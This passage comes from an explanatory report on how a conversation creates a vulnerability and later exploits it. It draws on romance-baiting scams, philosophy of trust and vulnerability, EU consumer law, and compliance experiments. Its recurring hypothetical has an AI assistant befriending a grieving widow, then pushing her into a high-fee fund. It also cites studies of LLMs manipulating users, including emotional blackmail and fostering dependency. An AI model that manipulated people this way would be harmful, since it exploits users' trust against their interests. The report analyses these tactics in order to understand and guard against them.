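# Creating a vulnerability early in a conversation and exploiting it later

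## How a conversation can create a weakness and later use it

In a two-stage pattern of influence, one party to a conversation brings the other into a weakened state, often by doing things that look harmless or kind, and later makes a request that succeeds because of that state. The state may be relief, trust, dependence on the speaker or tiredness. Confidence tricksters used this pattern long before computers. It matters more now because many people have long, personal conversations with AI systems, which can keep up a friendly exchange for weeks at very little cost.

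It is uncertain how many people use AI for emotional or social reasons. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that in a February 2026 survey, 10 percent of American adults said they use chatbots for emotional support or advice, and 4 percent for companionship. Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'* (2026) reports that 27 percent of American adults who use the internet have significant emotional or social uses for AI. Much of the gap probably comes from the categories, since "emotional or social" covers much more than support, and Elon University left out people who are not online. Even Pew's 10 percent amounts to tens of millions of people.

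### Persuasion, coercion and manipulation

Explanations of manipulation usually contrast it with rational persuasion and coercion. *Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) gives the example of a car dealership manager who wants her sales team to work longer hours. She can argue that shoppers stay out later in summer, so late shifts would bring in more commission, or she can offer overtime pay. Both count as rational persuasion because she openly gives her staff something to weigh and they remain free to refuse. If persuasion fails, she can coerce them by threatening their jobs, which leaves them able to think clearly but removes every acceptable option except hers.

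Manipulation interferes with how people make decisions. If the manager threatens to fire her staff when she has no authority to do so, she gives them a false picture of their options, and they choose based on it. Manipulation doesn't require a falsehood, though. In another example from Susser and colleagues, someone in the middle of a quarrel knows that their partner still feels guilty about an unrelated matter from the week before, and mentions it in passing to wear down the partner's resolve. They say that people feel used when someone coerces them and played when someone manipulates them.

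Many forms of influence are neither persuasion nor coercion, yet don't seem manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives the example of a candidate who dresses up for a job interview. Her clothes give the employer almost no evidence about what she is like on an ordinary day, but few people would call this manipulation. Philosophers disagree about what else an influence needs to count as manipulation.

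The same entry lists ten everyday tactics that Irving might use on Tonya, including charm, guilt and nagging. Most can be completed in a single exchange, but one, commonly called gaslighting, has two steps. Irving first makes Tonya doubt her own judgement so that she will rely on the advice he then gives her. That advice might look ordinary to someone who hadn't read what came before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also notes that gaslighting and "negging" (making people feel bad about themselves in order to steer them) may leave the target more open to further manipulation.

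### Setup moves and exploiting requests

A *setup move* is an earlier conversational move that puts the other person in a state where a later request is more likely to succeed. An *exploiting request* is a later request that succeeds, or is meant to succeed, because of that state. A setup move followed by an exploiting request is a *two-stage pattern*, whether or not anyone planned it, so an observer can describe what happened before settling what the parties intended. A *vulnerability* here means a state or disposition that makes a person easier to influence against their interests or considered judgement.

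The best-documented real example is the romance-baiting scam, in which criminals build a relationship by text message and then steer the victim into a fraudulent investment. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders from scam operations, most of them low-level workers who had survived trafficking, along with five scam victims. They divide the scam into three phases. In the "Hook", workers send messages in bulk and pick out the people who seem both well off and receptive. In the "Line", which lasts weeks or months, they write every day, mirror the target's interests and share an invented life story. The "Sinker" is the request for money.

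Almost nothing in the Line looks wrong. When Gressel and colleagues ran romance-baiting dialogues through three widely used content filters, the filters flagged 0.0 percent of them. The researchers attribute this to supportive conversation being benign in isolation. Most of the scam contains no harmful content for a filter to detect.

An earlier move is linked to a later exploiting request if the request would have failed without it. The test is to imagine the same person receiving the same request in the same circumstances, but without the earlier move. If they would have agreed anyway, the earlier move didn't affect the outcome, even if it was calculated.

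Human answers are seldom certain, so the test has a graded form as well. Compare the probability of a yes when the request follows the setup move with the probability of a yes to the same request on its own:

P(yes | setup move, request) − P(yes | request alone)

If three weeks of comfort raise the chance of agreement from 5 percent to 40 percent (invented numbers), the comfort has added 35 percentage points, even though refusal is still more likely.

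A later request can depend on an earlier move without exploiting a weakness. For example, a friend might explain compound interest on Monday and suggest a sensible savings plan on Friday. The suggestion might well have failed without Monday's lesson, but the lesson left the listener better able to judge the plan, and the plan succeeded on its merits. In the two-stage pattern, the request succeeds because the earlier move weakened the person. Identifying the pattern therefore requires asking both whether the earlier move made the difference and what it changed in the person.

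An experiment in the same study illustrates how hard it is to get evidence that bears directly on the test. For a week, 22 participants exchanged messages with two partners they believed were people. One was a human operator and the other was a language model set up to text like a human. Participants trusted the model more and complied with its requests 46 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for the human operators. That fits the idea that trust produces compliance. However, both partners had spent the week building rapport, and there was no third partner who made requests without doing so. The experiment therefore compares a more effective setup with a less effective one, in a small sample, and doesn't show how often participants would have complied with no setup.

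The pattern can occur within a single conversation. *EvoEmo (2025)*, a study of AI agents that haggle over prices, describes how a seller agent can remark vaguely early on that demand is high, then refer back to the remark to justify a hard line on price. It also describes how a long run of turns can wear down a buyer's resistance. In *CogManip*, Yue, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested 13 language models in 1,000 four-turn scenarios each and scored every dialogue for 15 manipulative strategies. Higher scores for emotional blackmail and fostering dependency went with the weakest resistance from the user (correlations of −0.81 and −0.73). However, GPT-4o both played the user and scored the dialogues, so the correlations describe how one model portrays a person giving way, which may not resemble how people do.

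### Dana

Five versions of one invented case make the differences easier to remember. Dana's husband died two months ago. She sleeps badly, and in the evenings she talks to an AI assistant, which listens, remembers her husband's name and asks how her day went. After three weeks she looks forward to these conversations more than to anything else. In most versions she is then urged to move her savings into a high-fee fund that she would have rejected outright a month earlier.

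In PLANNED, the assistant comforts Dana in order to sell her the fund. The sale is the aim from the first evening, and the comfort is there because it makes the sale more likely. (Whether an AI system can have an aim in this sense is a real difficulty. For now the word can mean what it would mean for a human adviser.)

Some human cases are very close to this. *Pig butchering* (Sierra and Koury, 2025) reports on Margaret Loke, a widow in her seventies in San Jose, who met a man calling himself Ed on Facebook. He sent her a "good morning" every day, and they told each other what they ate and where they went. Then he asked what investments she had. She began by trading $15,000, and within seconds an app showed a profit of what she said was about $24,000. After that she sent $120,000, then $490,000, then the last $62,000 of her retirement account, and finally $300,000 that she had borrowed against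 her home. The early profit was a second setup move that prepared her for the larger requests, as the daily messages had prepared her for the first.

In OPPORTUNISTIC, the assistant comforts Dana without intending to sell her anything. In the fourth week it gets a reason to recommend the fund, perhaps because the company that runs it has signed a deal, and it uses her trust to get her to agree. The messages of the first three weeks could be word for word the same as in PLANNED, so nobody who read only those messages could tell the two versions apart.

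In UNWITTING, the assistant comforts Dana and she comes to rely on it. She puts off calling her sister and becomes distressed when the service is down for an evening. She would now find it hard to refuse a request made through the assistant, but nobody makes one, so the conversation contains setup moves without an exploiting request. Many people in the Pew and Elon surveys may be in Dana's position, although neither figure measures reliance.

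In DIVIDED, one system creates the reliance and another uses it. A companion app keeps Dana company through the three weeks. A separate sales agent that has never spoken to her then reaches her through the app and urges her to move the money. Scam compounds already divide human labour this way. Gressel and colleagues found that 87 percent of the roughly 300 staff at one operation in Myanmar worked on the Hook and the Line. The rules required workers who had gained a victim's trust to pass the victim on to senior staff, who extracted the money.

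Lawful businesses also have reasons to place selling close to trusted conversation. OpenAI began to show advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026 and had extended them to Britain, Japan and several other countries by August. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the company chooses ads by the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and the user's earlier responses to ads. OpenAI says that it labels ads and keeps them separate from the answers, that ads do not influence the answers, that advertisers never see the chats, and that no ads appear near topics such as health or mental health. This is very different from a scam, and the assistant itself recommends nothing. The limits would keep ads away from Dana's conversation about her grief if the system classed it as mental health, but they might not keep ads away from a question about savings accounts that she asked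 the same assistant in the same window the following week.

In FOUND, Dana is already vulnerable when the conversation starts, because grief has left her lonely and ready to trust anyone who is kind to her. The assistant mentions the fund on the first evening and she agrees. Its request exploits a weakness that it did nothing to create. Susser and colleagues discuss a similar case, a Facebook document leaked in 2017. According to press reports, the document described how the platform could detect when teenagers as young as fourteen felt "stressed", "anxious" or a "failure", so that advertisers could use those moments. Facebook called the reports misleading and denied that it offered such targeting. On the press account, the platform detected moods the teenagers already had. The legal scholar Ryan Calo, whom Susser and colleagues quote, expects companies to go further and "create suckers,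 rather than waiting for one to be born".

Real cases tend to mix vulnerabilities a person already had with ones the conversation created. In ABC7 News' *Bay Area widower lured to fake romance, loses $1 million*, Larry told a stranger who was texting him that he had lost his wife. His loss came before the scam, but any trust he placed in the stranger developed through their messages. Loke also mentioned her loneliness when she described Ed's daily sweet talk. She may already have been lonely, his messages may have deepened her loneliness, or both. Dana's bereavement, like Larry's, came before the conversation, so it is a *found vulnerability* in all five versions. Her reliance on the assistant in the first four is a *created vulnerability* because she would not have relied on it, or not as much, without the setup moves.

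### What the versions leave open

Of the five versions, most people would name PLANNED first as manipulation. OPPORTUNISTIC has the same words and the same loss, but they came about differently. In FOUND, the assistant did nothing to weaken Dana, but that may not make the request any better from her point of view.

The two cases may also differ in when any manipulation began. If PLANNED is manipulation, the first kind message may already have been part of it, even though Dana had lost nothing by then and felt a little better. In OPPORTUNISTIC, the assistant had no plan to exploit Dana when it sent that message, and it is unclear whether a request made in the fourth week can make a message from the first week manipulative.

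Someone is responsible for the result in DIVIDED, but it is hard to say who, because the companion app never asked Dana for anything and the sales agent didn't make her vulnerable. Each company can blame the other while truthfully describing its own part.

Refunding Dana afterwards would restore her savings but would not reduce her reliance on the assistant. In UNWITTING, there is nothing to refund and no one meant her any harm, yet she is easier to take advantage of than she was three weeks earlier. Withdrawing the assistant would hurt her, but carrying on as before would leave her vulnerable to the next request. What the assistant's makers owe her, if anything, depends on whether unintentionally making someone vulnerable is enough to create a duty.

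## What a vulnerability is, and when one has been created

Whether the assistant made Dana vulnerable depends on what counts as a vulnerability and on how she would have fared without the assistant. Much of the philosophical work on vulnerability comes from bioethics, where the word means a raised risk of harm or a reduced ability to protect oneself from harm. In this sense, a patient can be vulnerable to infection without anyone trying to influence her. This report uses the word for a special case, being easy to influence against one's interests, but the distinctions that bioethicists draw still apply.

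### Sources and states

Some philosophers hold that every human being is vulnerable, because everyone has a body that can suffer and needs other people. Others use the word only for people at greater risk than most. Mackenzie, Rogers and Dodds (2013), in *Vulnerability*, keep both uses by sorting vulnerabilities according to their source and their state.

*Inherent* vulnerabilities come with being human. Everyone needs food, sleep and company, though a baby or a sick person needs more help to get them. *Situational* vulnerabilities come from circumstances, such as a flood. A family that loses its home in a rich country, with insurance and government help, may be vulnerable for some weeks, while the same flood could leave a family in a poor country vulnerable for years. Dana's need for company is inherent and her bereavement is situational. *Power and dignity* (Zardiashvili, 2024), a thesis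 on online advertising and European law, lists the loss of a loved one among the circumstances that leave people more open to influence. The two kinds of vulnerability overlap, as Mackenzie and colleagues admit. How badly the loss affects Dana depends partly on her resilience, which depends partly on what happened to her earlier.

A vulnerability can also be *dispositional* (potential) or *occurrent* (actual). All fertile women of childbearing age are dispositionally vulnerable to life-threatening complications in childbirth. A pregnant woman in poor health who lives far from a hospital may be occurrently vulnerable to them, and she needs help now, even though nothing has gone wrong yet.

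For Zardiashvili, a vulnerability becomes actual later, when someone tries to influence the person. Sugar in a packet is soluble but dissolves only in water. Similarly, a person alone in a dark room without a phone is open to manipulation, but nobody is there to manipulate them. Dana's vulnerability would then be only potential in UNWITTING, where nobody asks her for anything. On Mackenzie and colleagues' usage, it could already be actual, because she puts off calling her sister and an evening's outage distresses her, which are reasons to act before a salesman turns up. Zardiashvili's usage suits someone deciding whether manipulation took place, while Mackenzie and colleagues' is more useful to someone trying to prevent it.

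Mackenzie and colleagues call some situational vulnerabilities *pathogenic*. An abusive relationship or an unjust society can produce them. For example, a person with a cognitive disability needs carers, and that need exposes them to sexual abuse by a carer. A response meant to help can also produce a pathogenic vulnerability if it worsens the original weakness or adds a new one. In *Why bioethics needs a concept of vulnerability*, Rogers, Mackenzie and Dodds (2012) argue, for example, that the Australian federal government's 2007 intervention in the Northern Territory, ostensibly meant to protect vulnerable Aboriginal communities, made them vulnerable in new ways.

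UNWITTING looks like a small, private version of help that goes wrong. The assistant responded to Dana's loneliness, and she came to depend on it. But needing someone who has helped you can't be pathogenic in itself, since patients can need a good nurse without being harmed by it. Mackenzie and colleagues say that pathogenic vulnerability characteristically undermines autonomy or worsens a sense of powerlessness. Dana's looking forward to the evening conversations does neither. Putting off the call to her sister might, if she wants to ring but can't face it. If she simply prefers the assistant's company this month, it probably doesn't.

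### Who else is present

A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way if certain conditions arise. A glass in a padded box is still fragile, because it would break if someone took it out and dropped it. Many philosophers think dispositions are *intrinsic*, meaning that an exact copy of the object would have them too, wherever it was. The philosopher Jennifer McKitrick argues that some are *extrinsic*, and vulnerability is one of her examples. She imagines a city with a missile shield whose controls are outside the city. If someone switches off the shield, the city becomes vulnerable to attack, although nothing inside it has changed.

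The same can happen to Dana. Suppose that in OPPORTUNISTIC the assistant's owner signs its deal with the fund company while she is asleep. Her grief, trust and savings haven't changed when she wakes up, but she is more vulnerable because the owner of the system she confides in now has a reason to sell her something. If her sister comes to stay and insists on reading anything Dana signs, Dana becomes less vulnerable, again without changing herself. A company can therefore make a user more vulnerable without sending her any messages.

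The political philosopher Robert Goodin, known for arguing that we must protect people who are vulnerable to our choices, holds that a person is always vulnerable to particular agents and particular threats. On this view, "Dana is vulnerable" is incomplete until we specify whom and what she is vulnerable to. In DIVIDED, Dana may be vulnerable to the sales agent only because it reaches her through the companion app. If the same agent phoned her, she might hang up.

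One objection to the extrinsic view is that some weaknesses seem to make a person vulnerable without anything outside them, such as a blood vessel in the brain that is about to burst. Defenders of the view answer that bodily frailty makes vulnerability possible but is not the same thing. The objection matters less when the danger is influence, because influence always needs a source.

### Trust as accepted vulnerability

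Annette Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), separates trust from mere reliance. Immanuel Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock, and if he had slept in one day he would have disappointed them but not betrayed them. To trust someone is to rely on their good will, which gives them an opportunity to do harm. Baier first defines trust as "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will", and she includes vulnerability to a lack of good will.

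The word "accepted" can wrongly suggest a deliberate choice. Baier (1997) explains in *Response to Olli Lagerspetz* that trust needn't begin with a voluntary act and that the person who trusts needn't have imagined any betrayal. Dana can come to trust the assistant without deciding to.

Baier was writing about people, and it is doubtful whether an AI assistant has a will. If it doesn't, Dana arguably only relies on it, as Kant's neighbours relied on him. But she would probably feel betrayed if it sold her a bad fund, which suggests that she believes it has good will towards her. That belief makes her easier to influence, whether or not it is true.

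Trust also has limits. Baier analyses it as a three-place relation, in which one person trusts another *with something*. If I tell a friend my troubles, I trust her to listen and keep them to herself, and I may resent it if she tries to solve them. A babysitter who decides to paint the nursery purple has overstepped, even if she meant well. Dana spent three weeks talking to the assistant about her husband, and trusted it with her grief but not her savings. The recommendation succeeds because her trust has spread from her grief to her savings, perhaps without her noticing.

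Baier (1991) argues in *Trust* that the power to look after someone who trusts you is inseparable from the power to harm them. If nothing the assistant said about Dana's husband could hurt her, it's hard to see how anything it said about him could comfort her. So even well-placed trust is a vulnerability, and removing all of that vulnerability would also remove the good that trust does. Baier also warns that exploitation can go unnoticed for a long time when it is bland and friendly.

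In her earlier article, she also suggests that proper trust should survive both parties becoming aware of it. In PLANNED, Dana's trust would probably end as soon as she learned why the assistant was comforting her. In UNWITTING, the assistant has no such motive for her to discover.

### Create, deepen, trigger, reveal

Rogers and colleagues distinguish responses that worsen an existing vulnerability from those that create a new one. A setup move can also trigger a dormant vulnerability or show the speaker where one is, and all four effects are possible in Dana's case.

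- *Creating.* Before the first evening Dana did not rely on the assistant at all. Three weeks later she does.
- *Deepening.* Dana was already lonely. If evenings with the assistant replace evenings on the telephone with her sister, she may become lonelier.
- *Triggering.* The assistant remarks that tomorrow would have been her wedding anniversary. Dana weeps, and for an hour she would agree to almost anything. By morning she is as she was before. Zardiashvili gives introversion as an example of a trait that is not a vulnerability in itself but that a particular stimulus can turn into one.
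- *Revealing.* The assistant asks how she is managing, and Dana says that her husband always handled the money. She knows as much about money as she did a minute ago, but the assistant now knows that she is unsure of herself there. The leaked Facebook document, as the press described it, was about revealing.

A single message can do several of these things. A kind question about how the couple had planned for retirement could bring back Dana's grief, lead her to reveal that she has never chosen an investment, and make her rely a little more on whoever asked.

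Dana's new reliance is clearly a created vulnerability. Her loneliness is one only to the extent that the conversations deepened it. Triggering old grief creates an hour of new distress, so an exploitative request made within that hour takes advantage of a created vulnerability, but one made the following week does not.

It is harder to say whether revealing a vulnerability creates one. If vulnerability lies wholly inside Dana, her remark about the money created nothing. On the extrinsic view it may have, because she now faces a speaker who knows which weakness to exploit. That describes her position fairly, but it would also mean that a doctor creates a vulnerability by taking a medical history. It seems clearer to say that revealing an existing vulnerability makes it easier to exploit, and to keep "created" for changes in the person.

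### Created compared with what?

We can say that the assistant created a vulnerability only by comparing Dana as she is with Dana as she was or would have been. This comparison matters morally, though Goodin thinks that how someone became vulnerable to us doesn't affect our responsibilities. Rogers and colleagues disagree and side with the philosopher Eva Kittay, who argues that it does.

Suppose one could measure the chance that Dana would buy the fund if a friendly stranger rang and recommended it. After three weeks with the assistant the chance is 30 percent. (All the numbers here are invented.) What the assistant did to her depends on the baseline:

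| Baseline | Chance that Dana buys | Apparent effect of the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Dana before the first conversation | 20 percent | Raised it by 10 points |
| Dana after three weeks of talking to a careful human instead | 10 percent | Raised it by 20 points |
| Dana after three weeks of talking to nobody | 45 percent | Lowered it by 15 points |

Two months after the funeral, when the visitors had stopped coming, Dana could easily have become desperate for a kind voice if left on her own. The assistant spared her the worst of that. A good bereavement volunteer would have done the same and also got her to ring her sister.

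Dana's state before the first conversation is the easiest baseline to observe, but it doesn't account for how grief changes with time. Measured against it, the assistant appears to have made her 10 points worse, although she would have done worse still alone. If she had been recovering quickly anyway, the same baseline could have hidden harm the assistant caused.

The careful human baseline sets a standard of good conduct. A surgeon does a poor job if they save a leg but leave a limp that a better surgeon would have avoided, even if the patient would otherwise have lost the leg. The assistant may likewise have handled Dana badly and still left her better off than she would have been without it. Using this baseline also means judging what a careful person would have done, and Dana may have had no such person to talk to at eleven at night.

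Comparing Dana with how she would be if she had talked to nobody fits the word "create" best, because it shows what the conversations changed. But talking to nobody is rarely the real alternative. Without the assistant, Dana might have phoned her sister or downloaded a different app. The right comparison is with whatever she would most probably have done, which is harder to know. That comparison also covers all three weeks at once. If the assistant eased her loneliness for twenty evenings and talked her out of phoning her sister on the twenty-first, its overall effect could be good even though that one message did harm. To judge a single setup move, we have to imagine the same conversation without it.

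Dana now relies on this assistant, which she would not have done under any of the baselines. The assistant has therefore made her vulnerable to itself, even if it has made her less vulnerable to strangers on the phone. Two people who argue about whether it made Dana vulnerable may not disagree, because they may have different parties in mind.

### Digital vulnerability and the charge of emptiness

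European consumer law has a similar difficulty. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive normally judges a sales practice from the standpoint of an "average consumer", who is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. It makes an exception for identifiable groups who are vulnerable because of infirmity, age or credulity. If Dana is healthy and middle-aged, she would probably count as average.

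*Choice Architectures in the Digital Economy* (Helberger, Sax and colleagues, 2022) argues that this division does not hold online. Sellers can follow each customer, test different designs on them and build a "persuasion profile", an estimate of which kinds of appeal work best on that individual. Helberger and colleagues conclude that digital markets put practically every consumer in a position of weakness they call *digital vulnerability*. They trace it to the design of the marketplace and to what the seller knows, much as McKitrick traces the city's vulnerability to a switch outside its walls.

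Helberger and colleagues also claim that chatbots and virtual assistants, which learn about their users over time, can trigger vulnerabilities or even create new ones. *Protecting fairness and consumer choice in a digital economy* (2022), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, makes the same distinction between existing vulnerabilities and those "engineered in real time". A persuasion profile mostly reveals a weakness, and a well-timed offer triggers it. The claim that chatbots create new weaknesses is stronger. Helberger and colleagues support it by citing a 2013 work by Ryan Calo, so it is a reasonable prediction that needs evidence from people who have used such systems.

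If every consumer is vulnerable, and every friendship or low mood makes a person more so, the word may seem to apply to everyone. The same problem came up in research ethics. The Belmont Report, an American statement of principles from 1979, named particular groups as vulnerable, including the very sick and people in institutions. Later writers added to the list until it covered nearly everyone, and critics complained that the label no longer helped identify what each person needed. The legal scholar Norbert Reich has a related worry about consumer law, and wants to keep vulnerability separate from the ordinary weakness of consumers.

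The legal theorist Martha Fineman, who defends the universal view, replies that everyone is vulnerable, but to different degrees. Goodin answers that people in dire need come first. Both replies help to rank people, but neither gives a threshold above which vulnerability matters. Zardiashvili tries to be more exact by counting layers. Everyone has a baseline layer, and each personal trait, hard circumstance or unequal relationship adds another. Dana's bereavement and her reliance on the assistant would put her at "heightened" vulnerability, one step below "extreme". But the count gives the loss of a husband the same weight as a minor trait, and it would not change if her loneliness doubled.

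Creating a vulnerability means making someone more vulnerable than they were. Even if everyone is vulnerable to some degree, one can ask whether Dana became more so and whether the conversation was the reason. The definition excludes some changes. If the assistant calms her enough to read the fund's small print, it has changed her mood without making her easier to influence against her interests.

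The objection still has some force, though. If Baier is right, almost any kindness that earns Dana's trust makes her slightly more vulnerable, so most friendly conversations will contain something that could serve as a setup move. Showing that a conversation created a vulnerability is therefore not enough to show that anyone did wrong.

Lawmakers must decide how much of this to put in a general rule. BEUC's *Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2025) recommends redefining the average consumer to reflect everyone's potential vulnerability online. *Towards an EU Consumer Law Fit for the Digital Age* (2026), from the regulation think tank CERRE, says a fundamental revision is unnecessary. It suggests writing recent rulings of the EU's Court of Justice into the recitals of the planned Digital Fairness Act, with attention to how digital vulnerability depends on a person's situation. A court using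 BEUC's definition would presumably start by assuming that someone like Dana can be vulnerable online, while under CERRE's approach more might depend on what she could show about those three weeks.

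## Relief, commitment and fatigue: weaknesses created within minutes

Since the 1960s, psychologists have tested two-stage requests by sending strangers to ask people for favours. These experiments give cleaner evidence than scams do, because a control group hears the request without the first move. Most of the favours were small, such as filling in a questionnaire, and did little harm. Higher agreement therefore shows that the first move made people easier to influence, but not that it made them easier to influence against their interests.

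### Relief

Dariusz Dolinski and Richard Nawrat tested whether people become more compliant when a sudden fear turns out to be groundless. In one experiment in Poland, pedestrians heard a police whistle while they were jaywalking. They looked round, saw no police officer and carried on, and then a stranger asked them to spend ten minutes filling in a questionnaire. According to *Generate This Specific Sequence of Emotions*, a chapter in a trade book on persuasion, 59 percent agreed, compared with 46 percent of jaywalkers who heard no whistle and 41 percent of people walking along the pavement.

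Compliance was 13 percentage points higher among jaywalkers who heard the whistle than among jaywalkers who didn't, a difference that can't be explained by any tendency of jaywalkers to be more easy-going than other people. The whistle could still have worked through fear alone, but another of the five experiments in Dolinski and Nawrat's (1998) *"Fear-Then-Relief" Procedure for Producing Compliance* separates fear from relief. Drivers returned to their cars to find what looked like a parking ticket under the windscreen wiper. Those who discovered that it was only a leaflet became more willing to do a stranger a favour, while those whose ticket seemed genuine became less willing.

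Dolinski calls the sequence an "emotional see-saw" in *Two for the seesaw*. According to Gizmodo, the proposed explanation is that such an abrupt change of emotion disorients people and they briefly stop thinking critically. The stranger in the street made the request almost at once, so the experiment can't show how long the state lasts, but such disorientation probably passes within minutes.

A whistle might also make a jaywalker feel guilty, and guilt can raise compliance. Dolinski (2016), in *Techniques of Social Influence*, describes an experiment by Nicolas Guéguen in which a woman asked people to watch her bag, which held a package marked "horse meat". A second woman scolded them for it. Soon afterwards, 70 percent of them signed a petition to protect animals, compared with 40 percent of people who had not been through this. The scolding made no difference to how many people signed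 a petition about air pollution. This suggests that guilt mainly increases compliance with requests that make up for the offence, and answering a questionnaire hardly makes up for jaywalking. But in an older experiment, people who believed they had given someone electric shocks became more willing to help save California's sequoias, so guilt may still be part of the explanation.

Forgiveness seems to strengthen the effect of guilt. Brad Kelln and John Ellard led participants to believe they had broken a machine, then asked them to deliver envelopes around the campus. These participants took more envelopes than a control group, and more still if the experimenter had told them not to worry about the machine. If he withheld their four-dollar payment instead, they took fewer than the control group. Kelln and Ellard attribute this to people's dislike of being in someone's debt. An AI assistant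 could create such a debt in two messages by telling Dana it had missed her last night and then assuring her it didn't mind.

### Commitment

The *foot-in-the-door* technique starts with a small request and follows it with a large one. Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser introduced it to psychology in *Compliance without pressure* (1966). They telephoned women in Palo Alto, California, and asked them eight questions about the soaps they used. Three days later the caller asked to send five or six men to the house for two hours to go through the cupboards and list every household product. Of the 36 women who had answered the questions, 53 percent agreed, compared with 22 percent of the 36 who heard only the large request.

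Two other groups help explain the difference. Of the women who had agreed to answer questions but were never asked any, 33 percent accepted the visit, compared with 28 percent of those who had only talked with the caller before. Familiarity with the caller therefore accounts for little of the effect, and doing the first favour seems to matter more than agreeing to it.

In a second experiment, Freedman and Fraser asked householders to put a large "Drive Carefully" sign in their front gardens. Seventeen percent agreed when this was the first request, compared with 76 percent of those who had earlier accepted a small sign about safe driving. Nearly half agreed even when their first favour was for another cause, keeping California beautiful. The second request came about two weeks after the first and from a different person, so neither tiredness nor a liking for the first caller explains the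 higher rates well. Freedman and Fraser suggested that people who have done one favour begin to see themselves as the sort of person who does favours.

If so, a minute's conversation can change how a person sees herself for weeks, and someone else can use that change. In DIVIDED, the companion app might ask Dana to fill in a short "financial health check", and the sales agent that calls a fortnight later might benefit. Whether her new view of herself is a weakness depends on the second request, because a person who thinks of herself as helpful is easier to recruit for a good cause as well as a bad one.

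In *Fifteen Years of Foot-in-the-Door Research*, Arthur Beaman and colleagues (1983) concluded that the foot-in-the-door effect was real but weak, and that nearly half of the studies had found no effect or the reverse. A typical requester can therefore expect a smaller gap than the 31 and 59 points Freedman and Fraser found.

*Low-balling* changes the terms after the person has said yes. Burger and Caputo (2015) give the example of a car salesperson who agrees a price with a customer and then pretends to discover that the car has to cost $500 more. Cialdini and colleagues (1978) tested the technique by telephoning 63 psychology students about an experiment that would start at seven in the morning. When the caller gave the time at the outset, 31 percent agreed to come, compared with 56 percent when the caller got a yes before mentioning the time. Most who agreed also came, so 53 percent of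 the low-balled group turned up and 24 percent of the others.

Both groups knew the time before they gave their final answer, so the technique can work even when people know what they are agreeing to. The early yes made the difference, and its effect lasted at least until the appointment. One explanation is that people feel committed to what they have chosen. Jerry Burger and Richard Petty argued in 1981 that people feel they owe something to the person they said yes to. Burger and Caputo, who reviewed the research on low-balling, think several processes probably contribute.

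The two explanations lead to different predictions about DIVIDED. If Dana feels bound to the assistant, a separate sales agent should gain little from her earlier yes to the assistant. If she feels bound to the decision, the agent could raise the fund's fee after that first yes and still expect her to go ahead.

None of these techniques requires a human requester. Experimenters have obtained the foot-in-the-door effect by email, and Martin Adam, Michael Wessel and Alexander Benlian obtained it with a chatbot in *AI-based chatbots in customer service and their effects on user compliance* (2021). In their online experiment with 153 people, users were more likely to agree to give feedback on the service if the chatbot had first asked for something smaller. But giving feedback takes little effort, and customer-service chatbots in 2021 were far less fluent than today's assistants, so the result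 doesn't show how much a current assistant could get from Dana. Measuring that would require a group that receives the demanding request with no setup, which the week-long texting experiment by Gressel and colleagues lacked. Researchers would also need roughly 230 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 13-point difference like the one the whistle made.

### Fatigue

A 1999 meta-analysis by Burger found that foot-in-the-door works best when the first request takes some effort. Fennis, Janssen and Vohs (2009), in *Acts of Benevolence*, took this as a sign that the first request wears people down. They relied on the theory of *ego depletion*, which holds that self-control draws on a limited reserve, so using it leaves less for later. On their account, someone who has answered a set of demanding questions has less self-control left to refuse the next request. They tested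 the idea on 509 people in six main experiments and two follow-ups.

In the first experiment by Fennis and colleagues, 39 students were asked whether they would keep a food diary for two weeks. Of those who had first answered twenty questions about their eating habits, 74 percent agreed, compared with 40 percent of the others. The students who had answered the questions also came up with fewer arguments against their own opinion on tuition fees (3.1 on average, compared with 4.2), which the researchers took as a sign of depletion. The percentages match 14 students out of 19 and 8 out of 20. If one of the 14 had refused, the difference would have missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Commitment could also explain the higher rate of agreement, since people who have just described their healthy eating may want to live up to the description.

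The other experiments address some of these doubts. In one follow-up, 46 people in the street either answered eight questions about their health and lifestyle or showed a stranger three places on a map. Both conversations took about two and a half minutes. The people who had answered questions then gave up on an impossible tracing puzzle after 62 seconds on average, compared with 142 seconds for those who had helped with the map. So neither the length of the conversation nor the surprise of meeting a stranger explains the difference.

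In the third experiment, 37 students answered ten questions about the tax authority, which were hard for one group and easy for the other. Since both groups answered the same number of questions on the same subject, their commitment should have been about equal. The students with hard questions volunteered for 2.3 future studies on average, and the others for about one. The group with hard questions was also slower on the Stroop test, in which people name the ink colour of a word while ignoring its meaning. Slower students tended to volunteer for more studies, which fits the theory, but a third factor could have caused both the slowness and the volunteering.

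In the fourth and fifth experiments, depletion increased compliance only when combined with a favour or a compliment. In the fourth, 108 students crossed out every letter *e* on a page. Half of them then had to follow complicated new rules about which ones to cross out, which takes self-control. The experimenter next did some students a small favour by letting them off a boring mathematics test. Among these, the depleted students offered 96 minutes of voluntary work and the others 42. Without the favour, both groups offered about 43 minutes. The fifth experiment, with 100 students, used a compliment instead. After the compliment, 88 percent of depleted students agreed to a request, compared with 65 percent of the others. Without it, the depleted students agreed somewhat less often than the others, though that difference could easily have been chance.

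In this theory, a successful request needs both a tired person and a reason for them to agree, such as a favour to repay. Dana would have plenty of such reasons after three weeks of the assistant's kindness. The tiredness would have to be recent, because the requests in these experiments came within minutes of the first questions. Fennis and colleagues expected a longer gap to weaken the effect.

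Much of the evidence on whether depletion links the first request to the second comes from the same small group of researchers. Janssen, Fennis and colleagues tested the idea in two experiments in *The path of least resistance* (2008), and Fennis and Janssen returned to it in *Mindlessness Revisited* (2010). Ekker ran three more studies for a student thesis at the University of Twente, where Janssen worked, and the results did not straightforwardly support the idea.

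### The replication failures

For years ego depletion seemed very well established. In 2010 Martin Hagger and colleagues combined 198 tests in a meta-analysis and found an average effect of 0.62 standard deviations, which psychologists would call medium-sized. But a meta-analysis will overestimate an effect if researchers publish only the experiments that found it.

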